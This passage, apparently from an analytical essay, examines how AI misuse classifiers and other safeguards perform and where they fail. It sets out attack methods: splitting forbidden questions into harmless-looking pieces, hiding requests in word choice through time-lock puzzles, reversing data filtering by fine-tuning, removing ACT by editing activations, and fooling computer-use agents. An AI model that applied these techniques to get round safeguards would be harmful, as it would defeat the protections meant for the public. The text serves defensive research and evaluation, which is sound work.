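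Anthropic said that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and professional research that could be misused, but it didn't publish recall figures for the old and new classifiers. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better detector and how much from a higher threshold. Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, and its diagram also shows the boundary moving to let more requests through.

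Anthropic changed the cybersecurity settings with Fable 5.1, released in September. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that users can now look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is mainly defensive work. The classifier still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers usually don't have the source code. It also blocks exploit writing and attempts to break into systems, even for testing.

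Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from the new rule rather than from better detection. When a company stops forbidding an activity, alarms on it disappear even if the detector is no more accurate than before. The change still benefits the people who were getting those alarms.

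Fable 5.1 is better than Fable 5 at cyberattacks, so Anthropic chose a wide safety margin again. Fable 5.1's classifiers still raise more false alarms than those on Opus 5, but fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, so the looser rules don't seem to have made it much easier to get the model to do forbidden tasks.

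The fallback model also changed for flagged biology requests, which now go to Opus 5. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to the older Opus 4.8, probably because a stronger fallback would prevent less harm. Opus 5 wrote working Firefox exploits in 52.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Users whose harmless security requests trigger the classifier therefore get a weaker model than users whose harmless biology requests do.

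One coding benchmark gives a rough idea of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Some of that gap may be chance, and some may come from tasks that Anthropic means to block. But Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5, which scored 52.3%, so most users would gain from the newer model despite the interruptions.

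Testing of Fable 5.1 also found misses that a lower threshold can't easily prevent. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards, spent about 74 hours on tasks that required a working exploit and never got one from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten of the sessions it reported as possible breaks, the testers had asked only for things that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixes, explanations and small tools. Four of those sessions led to an exploit, but only after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. To block these requests, Anthropic would have to flag the same fixes and explanations when ordinary programmers ask for them.

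## Can any detector be proof against evasion in principle?

Attackers have got past nearly every detector that researchers tested seriously, but those failures don't prove that a better detector would fail too. A mathematical proof could settle whether it would, if the proof's assumptions fit the system. A detector that fires on every input trivially catches every attack, so the harder question is whether a detector can catch every attack and still let most harmless inputs through.

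### Detecting attacks or withstanding them

Researchers kept proposing detectors for altered images after Carlini and Wagner evaded ten of them, partly because detection looked like the easier task. A robust classifier has to label an altered picture of a cat "cat", while a detector only has to reject the picture. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if computing time doesn't matter, detection is easier only by a factor of two in the size of the alteration.

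Let d(x, y) be the distance between two images, a measure of how much they differ. A detector is robust at distance ε if it labels the original image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. Run the detector on the image, and if it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of that image for one the detector accepts, and use its label.

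This classifier is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose an attacker alters a cat picture x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. Any image x′ that the search considers is within ε/2 of x̂, so:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Within that distance, the detector either rejects an image or labels it "cat", so any image the search finds has the correct label. The search always finds one, because the original picture is in range and the detector accepts it. The same logic applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect any four wrong digits can correct any two.

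The classifier is far too slow to use because it must search an enormous number of images, but it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data seems to hold back robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power, so even a very slow robust classifier would be a breakthrough. Anyone who claims a breakthrough in detection is therefore also claiming one in classification, and other researchers can compare that claim with the best known classifiers.

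Tramèr checked 14 detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. For one published detector, the implied classifier would have been right 75% of the time against alterations of a size at which the best real classifier managed 30%. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. One team claimed to detect alterations larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have changed the digit itself.

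The theorem doesn't rule out a robust detector. It also works in reverse, so a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. If someone found a way to make classifiers more robust by using more computation per image, a strong detection result would be less surprising. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) uses Tramèr's construction to build a defence in which the learner first processes the unlabelled test inputs. It shows that, in theory, the learner then needs fewer training examples to become robust.

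A detector can have a guarantee against arbitrary inputs under stronger assumptions. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture, describes a method that Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2020. Given a new input, the method looks for two candidate rules that both fit the training examples but disagree about this input, and it abstains if it finds such a pair. If it finds none, and the true rule is among the candidates, its answer must be correct however the attacker chose the input. The method rarely abstains on inputs like the training examples, but it may abstain often on harmless inputs that are unusual. No one has a set of candidate rules known to include the true definition of "harmful".

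Tramèr's theorem applies only narrowly to language models. A guardrail that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless is already a classifier, so the theorem matters only if the developer adds a third verdict, such as "this looks manipulated". If the distance between two prompts is the number of tokens that differ, a three-verdict guardrail that handled every change of up to four tokens could be converted into a slow classifier that withstood any change of up to two. Adding a single token often defeated the guardrails that Bassani and Sanchez tested, so a claim to handle four-token changes would deserve suspicion. But most jailbreaks rewrite the whole prompt, and the theorem has little bearing on changes that large.

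### Judging meaning from text alone

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that judge what a text means. One of its arguments applies Rice's theorem (1953) to programs, which language models can write and which a filter might need to check for malware. According to the theorem, no procedure can read an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

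A perfect malware checker is impossible because it could be used to determine whether any harmless program P eventually finishes. A programmer could write a new program that runs P and then deletes the user's files. The new program is malware exactly when P finishes, so checking it for malware would determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

A problem of this kind is called undecidable, which means that every procedure fails on some program, but not how often it fails. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. They point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. A filter can also block every program it can't verify, but this causes more false alarms. The theorem rules out very little for a developer who accepts some errors.

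Another argument applies even when texts are short and computing power is limited. Suppose the model can rewrite its answer using any reversible rule the user gives it, and that a rewritten answer is as harmful as the original if the user can reverse the rule. For any innocent text, some reversible rule produces it from a forbidden one. A filter that checks only the answer therefore can't rule out that a soup recipe is a disguised weapon recipe, so it has to block either everything or nothing.

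This conclusion depends on the filter reading only the answer and tolerating no mistakes. An exchange classifier also reads the prompt, where it may find the rule. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result doesn't cover filters that combine inputs and outputs, and they didn't study methods that read a model's internal representations. In practice, text that looks like a soup recipe almost always is one, so a detector that treats it as one will rarely be wrong.

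### Permitted pieces of a forbidden whole

A filter could judge every text perfectly and still fail, because a user can combine harmless answers into something harmful. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, consists largely of functions that also have legitimate uses. Glukhov and colleagues point out that someone could request these functions in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot connect the requests.

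In the extreme case, a filter permits only two answers. If the model will choose between them on instruction, each answer can still give the user one bit of a forbidden text. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,250 characters would take 10,000 answers. So an attack exists, but it is slow and conspicuous, and a filter on the prompts might block the instructions. The user also has to know how to put the pieces together, just as the letters of the alphabet help only someone who knows what to spell.

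Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tested a more practical version. A small attacking model broke multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry into innocent-looking ones and put these to a larger model. Llama Guard 3 checked every prompt and every answer. For each original question, they measured the attacking model's confidence in the correct option before and after, and calculated:

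leakage = p_after · log(p_after / p_before)

If confidence rises from 25% to 80%, the leakage is about 0.93 with natural logarithms. On the biology questions, splitting leaked an average of 0.95 with one attacking model and 0.59 with another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for an automated jailbreak. Splitting also triggered the filter less often. With the first attacking model, out of about six exchanges per attack, the filter flagged an average of 0.34 for splitting and 1.15 for the jailbreak. On chemistry, splitting was clearly better with only one of the two attacking models.

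Answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project, so these numbers don't measure real harm. But the testers who combined permitted help from Fable 5.1 with a weaker model's work sometimes produced an exploit.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that limits leakage makes the model less useful to honest users, because attackers and honest users can use the same facts. They analyse a defence that returns an empty answer more often when a question could leak more. If leaks add up, halving the permitted leak per answer only doubles the number of questions an attacker must ask, so the defence must also limit the number of questions.

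### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

Companies usually want a filter to use much less computation than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit that difference with a time-lock puzzle, which locks a message so that opening it takes a fixed amount of computation.

The standard puzzle starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

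solution = r^(2^t) mod n

With r = 5, n = 33 and t = 10, ten squarings give 31. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can instead calculate (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, and work out that 5⁴ leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. Factoring a very large n is believed to be infeasible, and extra processors don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The sender, who knows the factors, can therefore lock a message quickly, while everyone else has to do all t squarings to open it.

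A block of random-looking numbers in a prompt would be suspicious, so Ball and colleagues hide the puzzle in the choice of words. A language model picks each word partly at random. If two words are equally likely, a 0 can select one and a 1 the other, so a string of random bits produces an ordinary-looking text. The attacker uses the puzzle as those bits. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the bits from its prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the hidden request. On other prompts, it almost always behaves normally.

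If a fast filter could tell these prompts from innocent ones, someone could use it to tell a puzzle from random bits without doing the t steps, which would contradict the assumption that the puzzle is secure. Any fast filter must therefore do almost no better than chance, so its recall on these attacks is about equal to its false positive rate. A filter that fires on 0.1% of innocent prompts also fires on about 0.1% of the attacks. Limiting the number of attempts wouldn't help, because the attack works the first time.

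Ball and colleagues also prove versions that defeat much more powerful filters, including any that runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of feasible computation. In these versions, the model has a deliberate back door because it either shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message.

### How much of this applies to deployed systems?

Ball and colleagues show that for any model, someone could build a modified version that no fast prompt filter can protect. They don't show that an honestly trained model has this weakness. Marinov and Fitzgerald make the same point in their notes from a lecture by Greg Gluch, one of Ball's co-authors. There is no reason to expect an ordinary model to reconstruct the random bits behind its prompt and look for a puzzle in them. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have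 Holes* (2025) presents the result as a limit on every filter-based system, which is broader than the theorem.

Ball and colleagues reply that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that people had considered contrived. That is a good reason to take the theorem as a warning, particularly for an outside body that has to filter a model it doesn't trust, since a company that filters its own model knows much more about how the model works.

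The theorem also requires a very large gap in computing power. If opening the puzzle takes t steps, the theorem covers filters limited to roughly t^ε steps, for some ε below 1. With ε = 0.5 and a trillion steps for the model, the filter would be limited to about a million. A classifier a tenth as large as the model isn't nearly that weak, and OpenAI's second-stage monitor is a reasoning model. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, though an attacker might still fool one.

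Deployed systems also check answers, and an output filter could recognise the ordinary harmful answer that the model gives in the prompt-filter construction. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem against output filters that holds even for filters more powerful than the model. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates the theorem formally, shows that the proof replaces both the model and the measure of harm. The new measure counts an answer as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution. This could describe a business plan whose damage nobody can predict without carrying it out, but it poorly describes readable instructions for making a weapon.

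A probe can also avoid the gap in computing power, because it reads what the main model has already computed. Once Ball's constructed model has solved the puzzle, the harmful request is present in its internal state. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that probes still face the same limit, because a model computes its activations from the input. The paper considers triggers built with a secret key, which no feasible procedure can predict from the input alone. But a model that acts on the trigger has to detect it internally, so the trigger may be detectable in its activations. The proof seems to need the further assumption that it isn't. Bailey and colleagues' attacks are better evidence against relying on probes, since they evaded probes on ordinary models.

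The experiments support the general worry about evasion more than they support the theorem. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the final version of their paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) tried 1,097 jailbreak prompts on two small guardrail models. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of the prompts in plain form and 66% to 88% when they were written in simple codes. ShieldGemma missed 79% even in plain form. Better training might teach filters of the same size to recognise these codes, so the failures don't show that the filters lack the computing power to do so.

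A follow-up study by Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, who used a simple code to get forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, has a similar problem. Quanta Magazine reports that the code got past these systems' filters, but Ball and colleagues describe the study as an attack on the models' internal safety training. If they are right, the models decoded the requests and answered them anyway, so a weak external filter can't explain the result.

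Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested for a limit by giving filters around several models more and more queries to work with. The rate of harmful outputs fell but levelled off above zero. They identified harm by keywords, and some of the filters also relied on keywords, so the plateau may reflect their measurements more than any real limit. Zero is also a demanding target, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a harmful answer would hardly matter.

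### Whether an attacker can afford it

A proof that an attack exists doesn't necessarily show how long the attack would take to find. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) points out that theorists had mostly studied only whether adversarial examples exist. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) distinguishes a world where attackers with realistic computers can find almost every adversarial example from one where some examples take too much computation to find. The paper offers the first provable evidence that computational hardness can help a defender.

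Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, count the questions an attacker has to ask. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows how the developer trained the classifier, but doesn't know the training examples. The attacker asks yes-or-no questions about the classifier's verdicts and then chooses a plan of attack. Let p be the largest share of the possible classifiers that any one plan works against. With q answers the attacker can choose between at most 2^q plans, which together work against at most a share 2^q·p. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker therefore needs:

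q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / p)

If no plan works against more than one in a million of the possible classifiers, an attacker needs at least 20 questions for a 99% chance of success. This guarantee is weak, and the minimum grows by only one question each time the one-in-a-million limit is halved. To guarantee that an attacker needs thousands of questions, the classifier's mistakes would have to be extraordinarily unpredictable.

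Głuch and Urbanke prove that this can happen in a simple two-dimensional task. If the classifier copies the label of the nearest training example, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of examples. They suspect that neural networks are much less secure, so the result mainly shows that a defence can hold against attackers with limited queries even if an unlimited attacker would always succeed.

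An attacker's cost also depends on how many queries the system flags. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that a flagged query costs more than an unflagged one because it can lead to a suspended account. Suppose each query costs one cent and each flag costs the attacker $10 for a new account. An attack with 10,000 queries and 1,000 flags then costs $10,100. Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that triggered 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags, in some cases by making many more queries. With 7.3 times fewer flags and twice as many queries, the cost in this example falls to about $1,570.

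*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The search for these jailbreaks triggered many flags, which gives a company a chance to notice the attack before it succeeds.

In practice, testers still find attacks, but finding them can take much longer than it used to. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but finding one for biological misuse took its experts 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to break, while others' take about five hours. The theorems don't explain this tenfold difference, because the same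 mathematical limits apply to every company. The speaker attributes improvements mainly to the effort and money that companies put into safeguards, rather than to more capable models.

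## What helps besides a better detector?

A company can make a safeguard more effective without improving its detector. Bans and query limits give an attacker fewer attempts, while quick retraining and bug bounties shorten the time a working attack stays useful. Other measures lower s0, the chance that an undetected attack succeeds, so they help most when the detector fails. In the earlier example of an attacker who evades the detector 90% of the time, lowering s0 from 80% to 20% would cut attack success from 72.2% to 18.2%.

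### Banning accounts

The earlier example assumed 95% recall and success rates of 80% for undetected attempts and 2% for detected ones. If the company bans the attacker at the first flagged failure, the attacker's overall chance of success is at most about 6%, however many attempts they plan. If it waits for the third flagged failure, to protect innocent users from false alarms, the chance rises to about 17%.

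New accounts undo much of the benefit of bans. An attacker with ten accounts succeeds at least once about 46% of the time, even if the company bans each account at its first flagged failure. With 50 accounts the chance is about 95%, the same as for 50 attempts without bans. On average, the first success takes about 17 accounts, which cost about $170 in total at $10 each, or about $17,000 if each needs a new verified identity that costs $1,000. The value of a ban therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to open a new account, and making that harder usually means asking honest users for identification too.

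Attackers can also practise away from the real system. In Carlini and Wagner's work on images, attackers trained their own copy of a detector and rarely failed against the real one. If practice on a similar open model produces a wording that the detector catches only 10% of the time, the attacker's chance of success is the 88% calculated earlier, so bans hardly matter.

Query limits count every attempt, including those the detector misses. But when the automated search that Nasr and colleagues ran against prompt-injection detectors succeeded, it usually needed fewer than 50 queries. A programmer's AI agent can easily make more requests than that in a day, so a limit low enough to stop such a search would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. Limits are more useful against searches that need many thousands of queries.

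### Retraining on new attacks

A company can fix each weakness in a detector soon after someone finds it, rather than try to build a detector that no one can evade. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six kinds of jailbreak. For each kind, they had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on one successful example, using other harmful requests. Then they fine-tuned a guardrail model on the variations and on harmless conversations, and set its threshold so that refusals of harmless requests barely rose.

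Averaged over three protected models, attack success fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on modified versions that the guardrail had not trained on. Much of this reduction came from training on variations of the original examples. Over both sets of attacks, the success rate was about 12% when the guardrail trained only on the original examples and 1.3% when it also trained on all the variations. However, nobody designed the modified attacks to get past the retrained guardrail.

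The method also needs someone to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a company can recognise harmful answers after sending them. This requires another detector, but it can take hours and involve people, since it doesn't delay the user's answer. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that retraining may be inadequate when a single answer can cause great harm.

Detectors get worse over time without retraining. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from 2023, ordered by date. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels, with no new human labels, cut misses over the whole period from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

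Retraining the detector on its own labels works because most new jailbreaks resemble older ones. The detector labels a slightly unfamiliar attack correctly, learns from it, and can then recognise attacks that differ a little more. It fails on completely new attacks, probably because it labels them harmless and then trains on the wrong label. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second method that attaches a suspected jailbreak to other harmful questions and checks whether the model answers them. This method missed more jailbreaks overall but found some that the retrained detector had missed. They assumed throughout that attackers weren't adapting to the detector.

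Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used a largely automated process to update its guardrail product since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples, after which AI agents write about 4,000 training examples and retrain the guardrail. Half of the new examples are harmless. For a new jailbreak style, these include harmless requests in the same style, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block everything written that way. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over.

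Those hours start only when someone confirms the threat. If an attack circulates for 20 days before anyone notices, cutting the repair time from five days to one shortens the exposure from 25 days to 21. At that point, discovering attacks sooner would help more than retraining faster.

### Paying people to report attacks

Companies can find attacks sooner by offering bug bounties and monitoring for jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues expect monitoring to help most if the people who find jailbreaks are mostly well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers. A company can retrain its detector on the attacks it finds before the same methods cause harm.

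A bounty programme only reveals attacks that participants are able to try and willing to report. In the programme for safeguards similar to Fable 5's, participants couldn't automate their attacks, although automated searches have beaten Anthropic's classifiers. Someone who finds a valuable jailbreak may also prefer to use or sell it. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that no serious attack exists.

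### Filtering the training data

A model can't easily explain something it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that could be misused from the training data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They tested the models on relatively harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

The filter works in two stages. A keyword list screens every document, and any document containing at least two of the keywords goes to a small classifier, which removes it if its score is above a threshold. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the keyword list catches, about 8% of the total.

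Data filtering still needs a detector, but the detection is easier. It happens before the model is trained, so no user can keep rewording a request until it gets through. Most of the documents weren't written to evade detection, and a false alarm removes a document instead of blocking someone's question. A miss matters less too, because one overlooked document usually adds little to a model's knowledge.

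The filtered models scored around chance on the harder version of the test, in which they couldn't compare the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the researchers had removed. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

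Removing whole documents also removes the useful text in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same loss of medical knowledge, their models kept more knowledge of biology than models trained with document filtering. The largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. They also found that a poor classifier can still filter well if its threshold is low enough and the model being trained is large enough to make up for the lost useful text.

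The strongest objection is that relearning is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for no more than about $80, even for the largest model. They estimate that someone with suitable text could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

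O'Brien and colleagues agree that this much computation is no real obstacle, but they think getting good training text might be. Their fine-tuning collection and its tests together cost more than $200,000 to make. This argument is stronger for specialised laboratory knowledge than for protein sequences, which are in public databases.

Training can also make relearning slower. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents, then used some of them for one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At about one billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical research papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about a twentyfold increase, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model trained on. The method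 also reduced the model's biology performance slightly more than filtering alone did.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, models trained on filtered data used it well. Adding circuit breakers mostly prevented this, but no combination of defences they tried withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the answer. Filtering data is also a poor way to prevent behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as writing insults.

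Filtering documents out of the training data deprives honest users of the same knowledge as attackers. A doctor would have little use for a model that knows no medicine, and the filter can't make an exception for one user. A hosting company can partly get around this by giving trusted users a model with access to a database of the missing documents.

### Training a model to see through disguises

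Many jailbreaks work on models that would refuse the same request in plain words. Activation consistency training (ACT) is meant to make a model treat the jailbreak and the plain request alike. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) adapts ACT to models that reason before they answer.

Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a disguised version. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain request, and the model in training reads the disguised one. Chat software adds the same few tokens after every user message, just before the model starts to reason. At those tokens, usually about six, the training reduces this loss:

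L = Σ ‖h_disguised − h_plain‖²

The loss sums the squared differences between the two requests' activations over every layer and every shared token. If the plain request gives activations of (2, 1) at some point and the disguised one gives (4, −1), that point adds 2² + 2² = 8 to the loss. A similar term for ordinary requests preserves the model's other behaviour. About 100 pairs and 100 ordinary requests were enough.

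Shah and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each protected model. It saw the replies and a score for each, and had 40 attempts at every harmful task. The first two columns of numbers below give the share of tasks on which at least one attempt worked, and the last two give scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test:

| Model | Attacks, original | Attacks, with ACT | MMLU, original | MMLU, with ACT |
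|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 80.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 75.9% | 70.1% |

These are large improvements against an attacker that adapts, but general knowledge drops by 3 to 8 points. The protection seems to take effect before the model reasons. When the researchers replaced the ACT models' reasoning with reasoning that favoured the harmful answer, the models still refused at least 98% of the time.

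But the attacking model had only seven billion parameters, and Nasr and colleagues used stronger attackers to break several earlier training-based defences. ACT was also much weaker against prompt injection. An adaptive attacker given eight attempts per task succeeded on 37% to 96% of tasks, depending on the model.

ACT has no separate detector, but the model still has to recognise a request despite its disguise, so it probably contains a hidden detector, as circuit breakers do. ACT also can't help with requests that the model would answer even if they were asked plainly. Someone who can edit the model's activations can easily remove the defence. On Qwen3-8B, subtracting a single direction from the activations made the protected model comply with most jailbreaks again.

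### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

An agent can follow a malicious instruction in an email because the same model reads the email and chooses what to do next. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a system that separates the two jobs. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program. A second model reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, and can only return values for the program to use. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.

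Suppose a user asks an agent to send the notes from a meeting to Ana. The plan is to find the notes, look up Ana's address and send the email. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, the agent won't delete them, because the plan has no step for deleting files. If the hidden text instead changes the address, a label marks the address as coming from an untrusted source, and a policy can stop the email. Neither protection requires the software to judge whether the text looks malicious.

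*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. An independent test found a much larger drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. It completed 67% and 71% of the tasks with the policies off and no attack, but 37.5% with either model when the policies were on.

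The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but only five of 622 attacks succeeded without them. Separating the planner from the untrusted text provided most of the protection, while the policies caused most of the drawbacks. These were AgentDojo's standard attacks, though, and an attacker who knew the policies were off would focus on changing the values. Garby and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with their own system, which completed 65% to 75% of the tasks and let two of 1,296 attacks through, partly because its planner can mark certain data as trusted in advance.

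In both of those attacks, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The agent did what the user asked. A rule based on where text comes from could block these attacks only by stopping the agent from acting on any file. To tell real bills from fake ones, the system would have to judge what the text says, which is a detector's job.

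The performance loss is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner has to prepare for screens it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote out many possible branches in advance, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add new actions but could mislead the agent about what was on the screen, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice. The researchers tried to catch this by comparing the screen with the page's code and by asking a second model. Both checks are detectors, and an attacker could exploit weaknesses in both.

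CaMeL also does nothing about jailbreaks. It trusts the user's request completely, so a user who wants something harmful can simply ask for it.

### Giving the strongest models to vetted users

A company can also check people instead of prompts, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners. An attacker can reword a request hundreds of times but can't as easily fake an employer and a research record.

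Vetting is still detection, with misses and false alarms. Suppose a company rejects 90% of the attackers who apply and gives the rest a model with no detector. If each accepted attacker makes one attempt with an 80% chance of success, 8% of all attackers succeed. This is slightly worse than the 5.9% who succeed when everyone gets the model with the detector in the first example. If the company vets users and also keeps the detector, the figure falls to about 0.6%, but the accepted specialists then get the false alarms that vetting could have spared them.

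Vetting most burdens honest people who are hard to check, such as independent researchers, students and staff of small foreign laboratories. An accepted user may also turn out to be malicious, or someone malicious can gain access to their account. A company could log what vetted users do and investigate later, which interrupts nobody but again depends on someone noticing misuse.

Data filtering can provide a safer model for everyone except trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a related technique that trains a model to keep dangerous knowledge in a small set of its parameters. The developer can remove those parameters from the public version and keep them in the version for trusted users, without training two models from scratch.

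### Open and hosted models

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can delete any external detector, and no company can ban them. The measures compare as follows when the user is the attacker, except for CaMeL, where the attacker is someone else:

| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Bans and query limits | Useful if new accounts are hard to get | No effect |
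| Rapid retraining and bounties | One update protects every user | Attackers can keep the old version |
| Data filtering | Limits what a successful jailbreak reveals | Lasts longest, but cheap to reverse with the right data |
| ACT | Attackers have to find a prompt that works | Users can remove it by editing activations |
| CaMeL | Protects users from injected instructions | Protects them equally well |
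| Vetted access | The company can withdraw it | Ends when someone shares the weights |

CaMeL works equally well on open models because it protects the person running the agent, who therefore has no reason to remove it. The same is true of a prompt-injection detector. Data filtering is the best of these options against deliberate misuse of an open model, because an attacker has to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model instead of just switching off a safeguard.

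A company that hosts its model can combine all six. Filtering is probably less urgent in that case, because users can't fine-tune the model freely and the company can correct a weak safeguard later. The developer of an open model has to decide what to filter before training begins, and can't recall the copies if the filter missed something.
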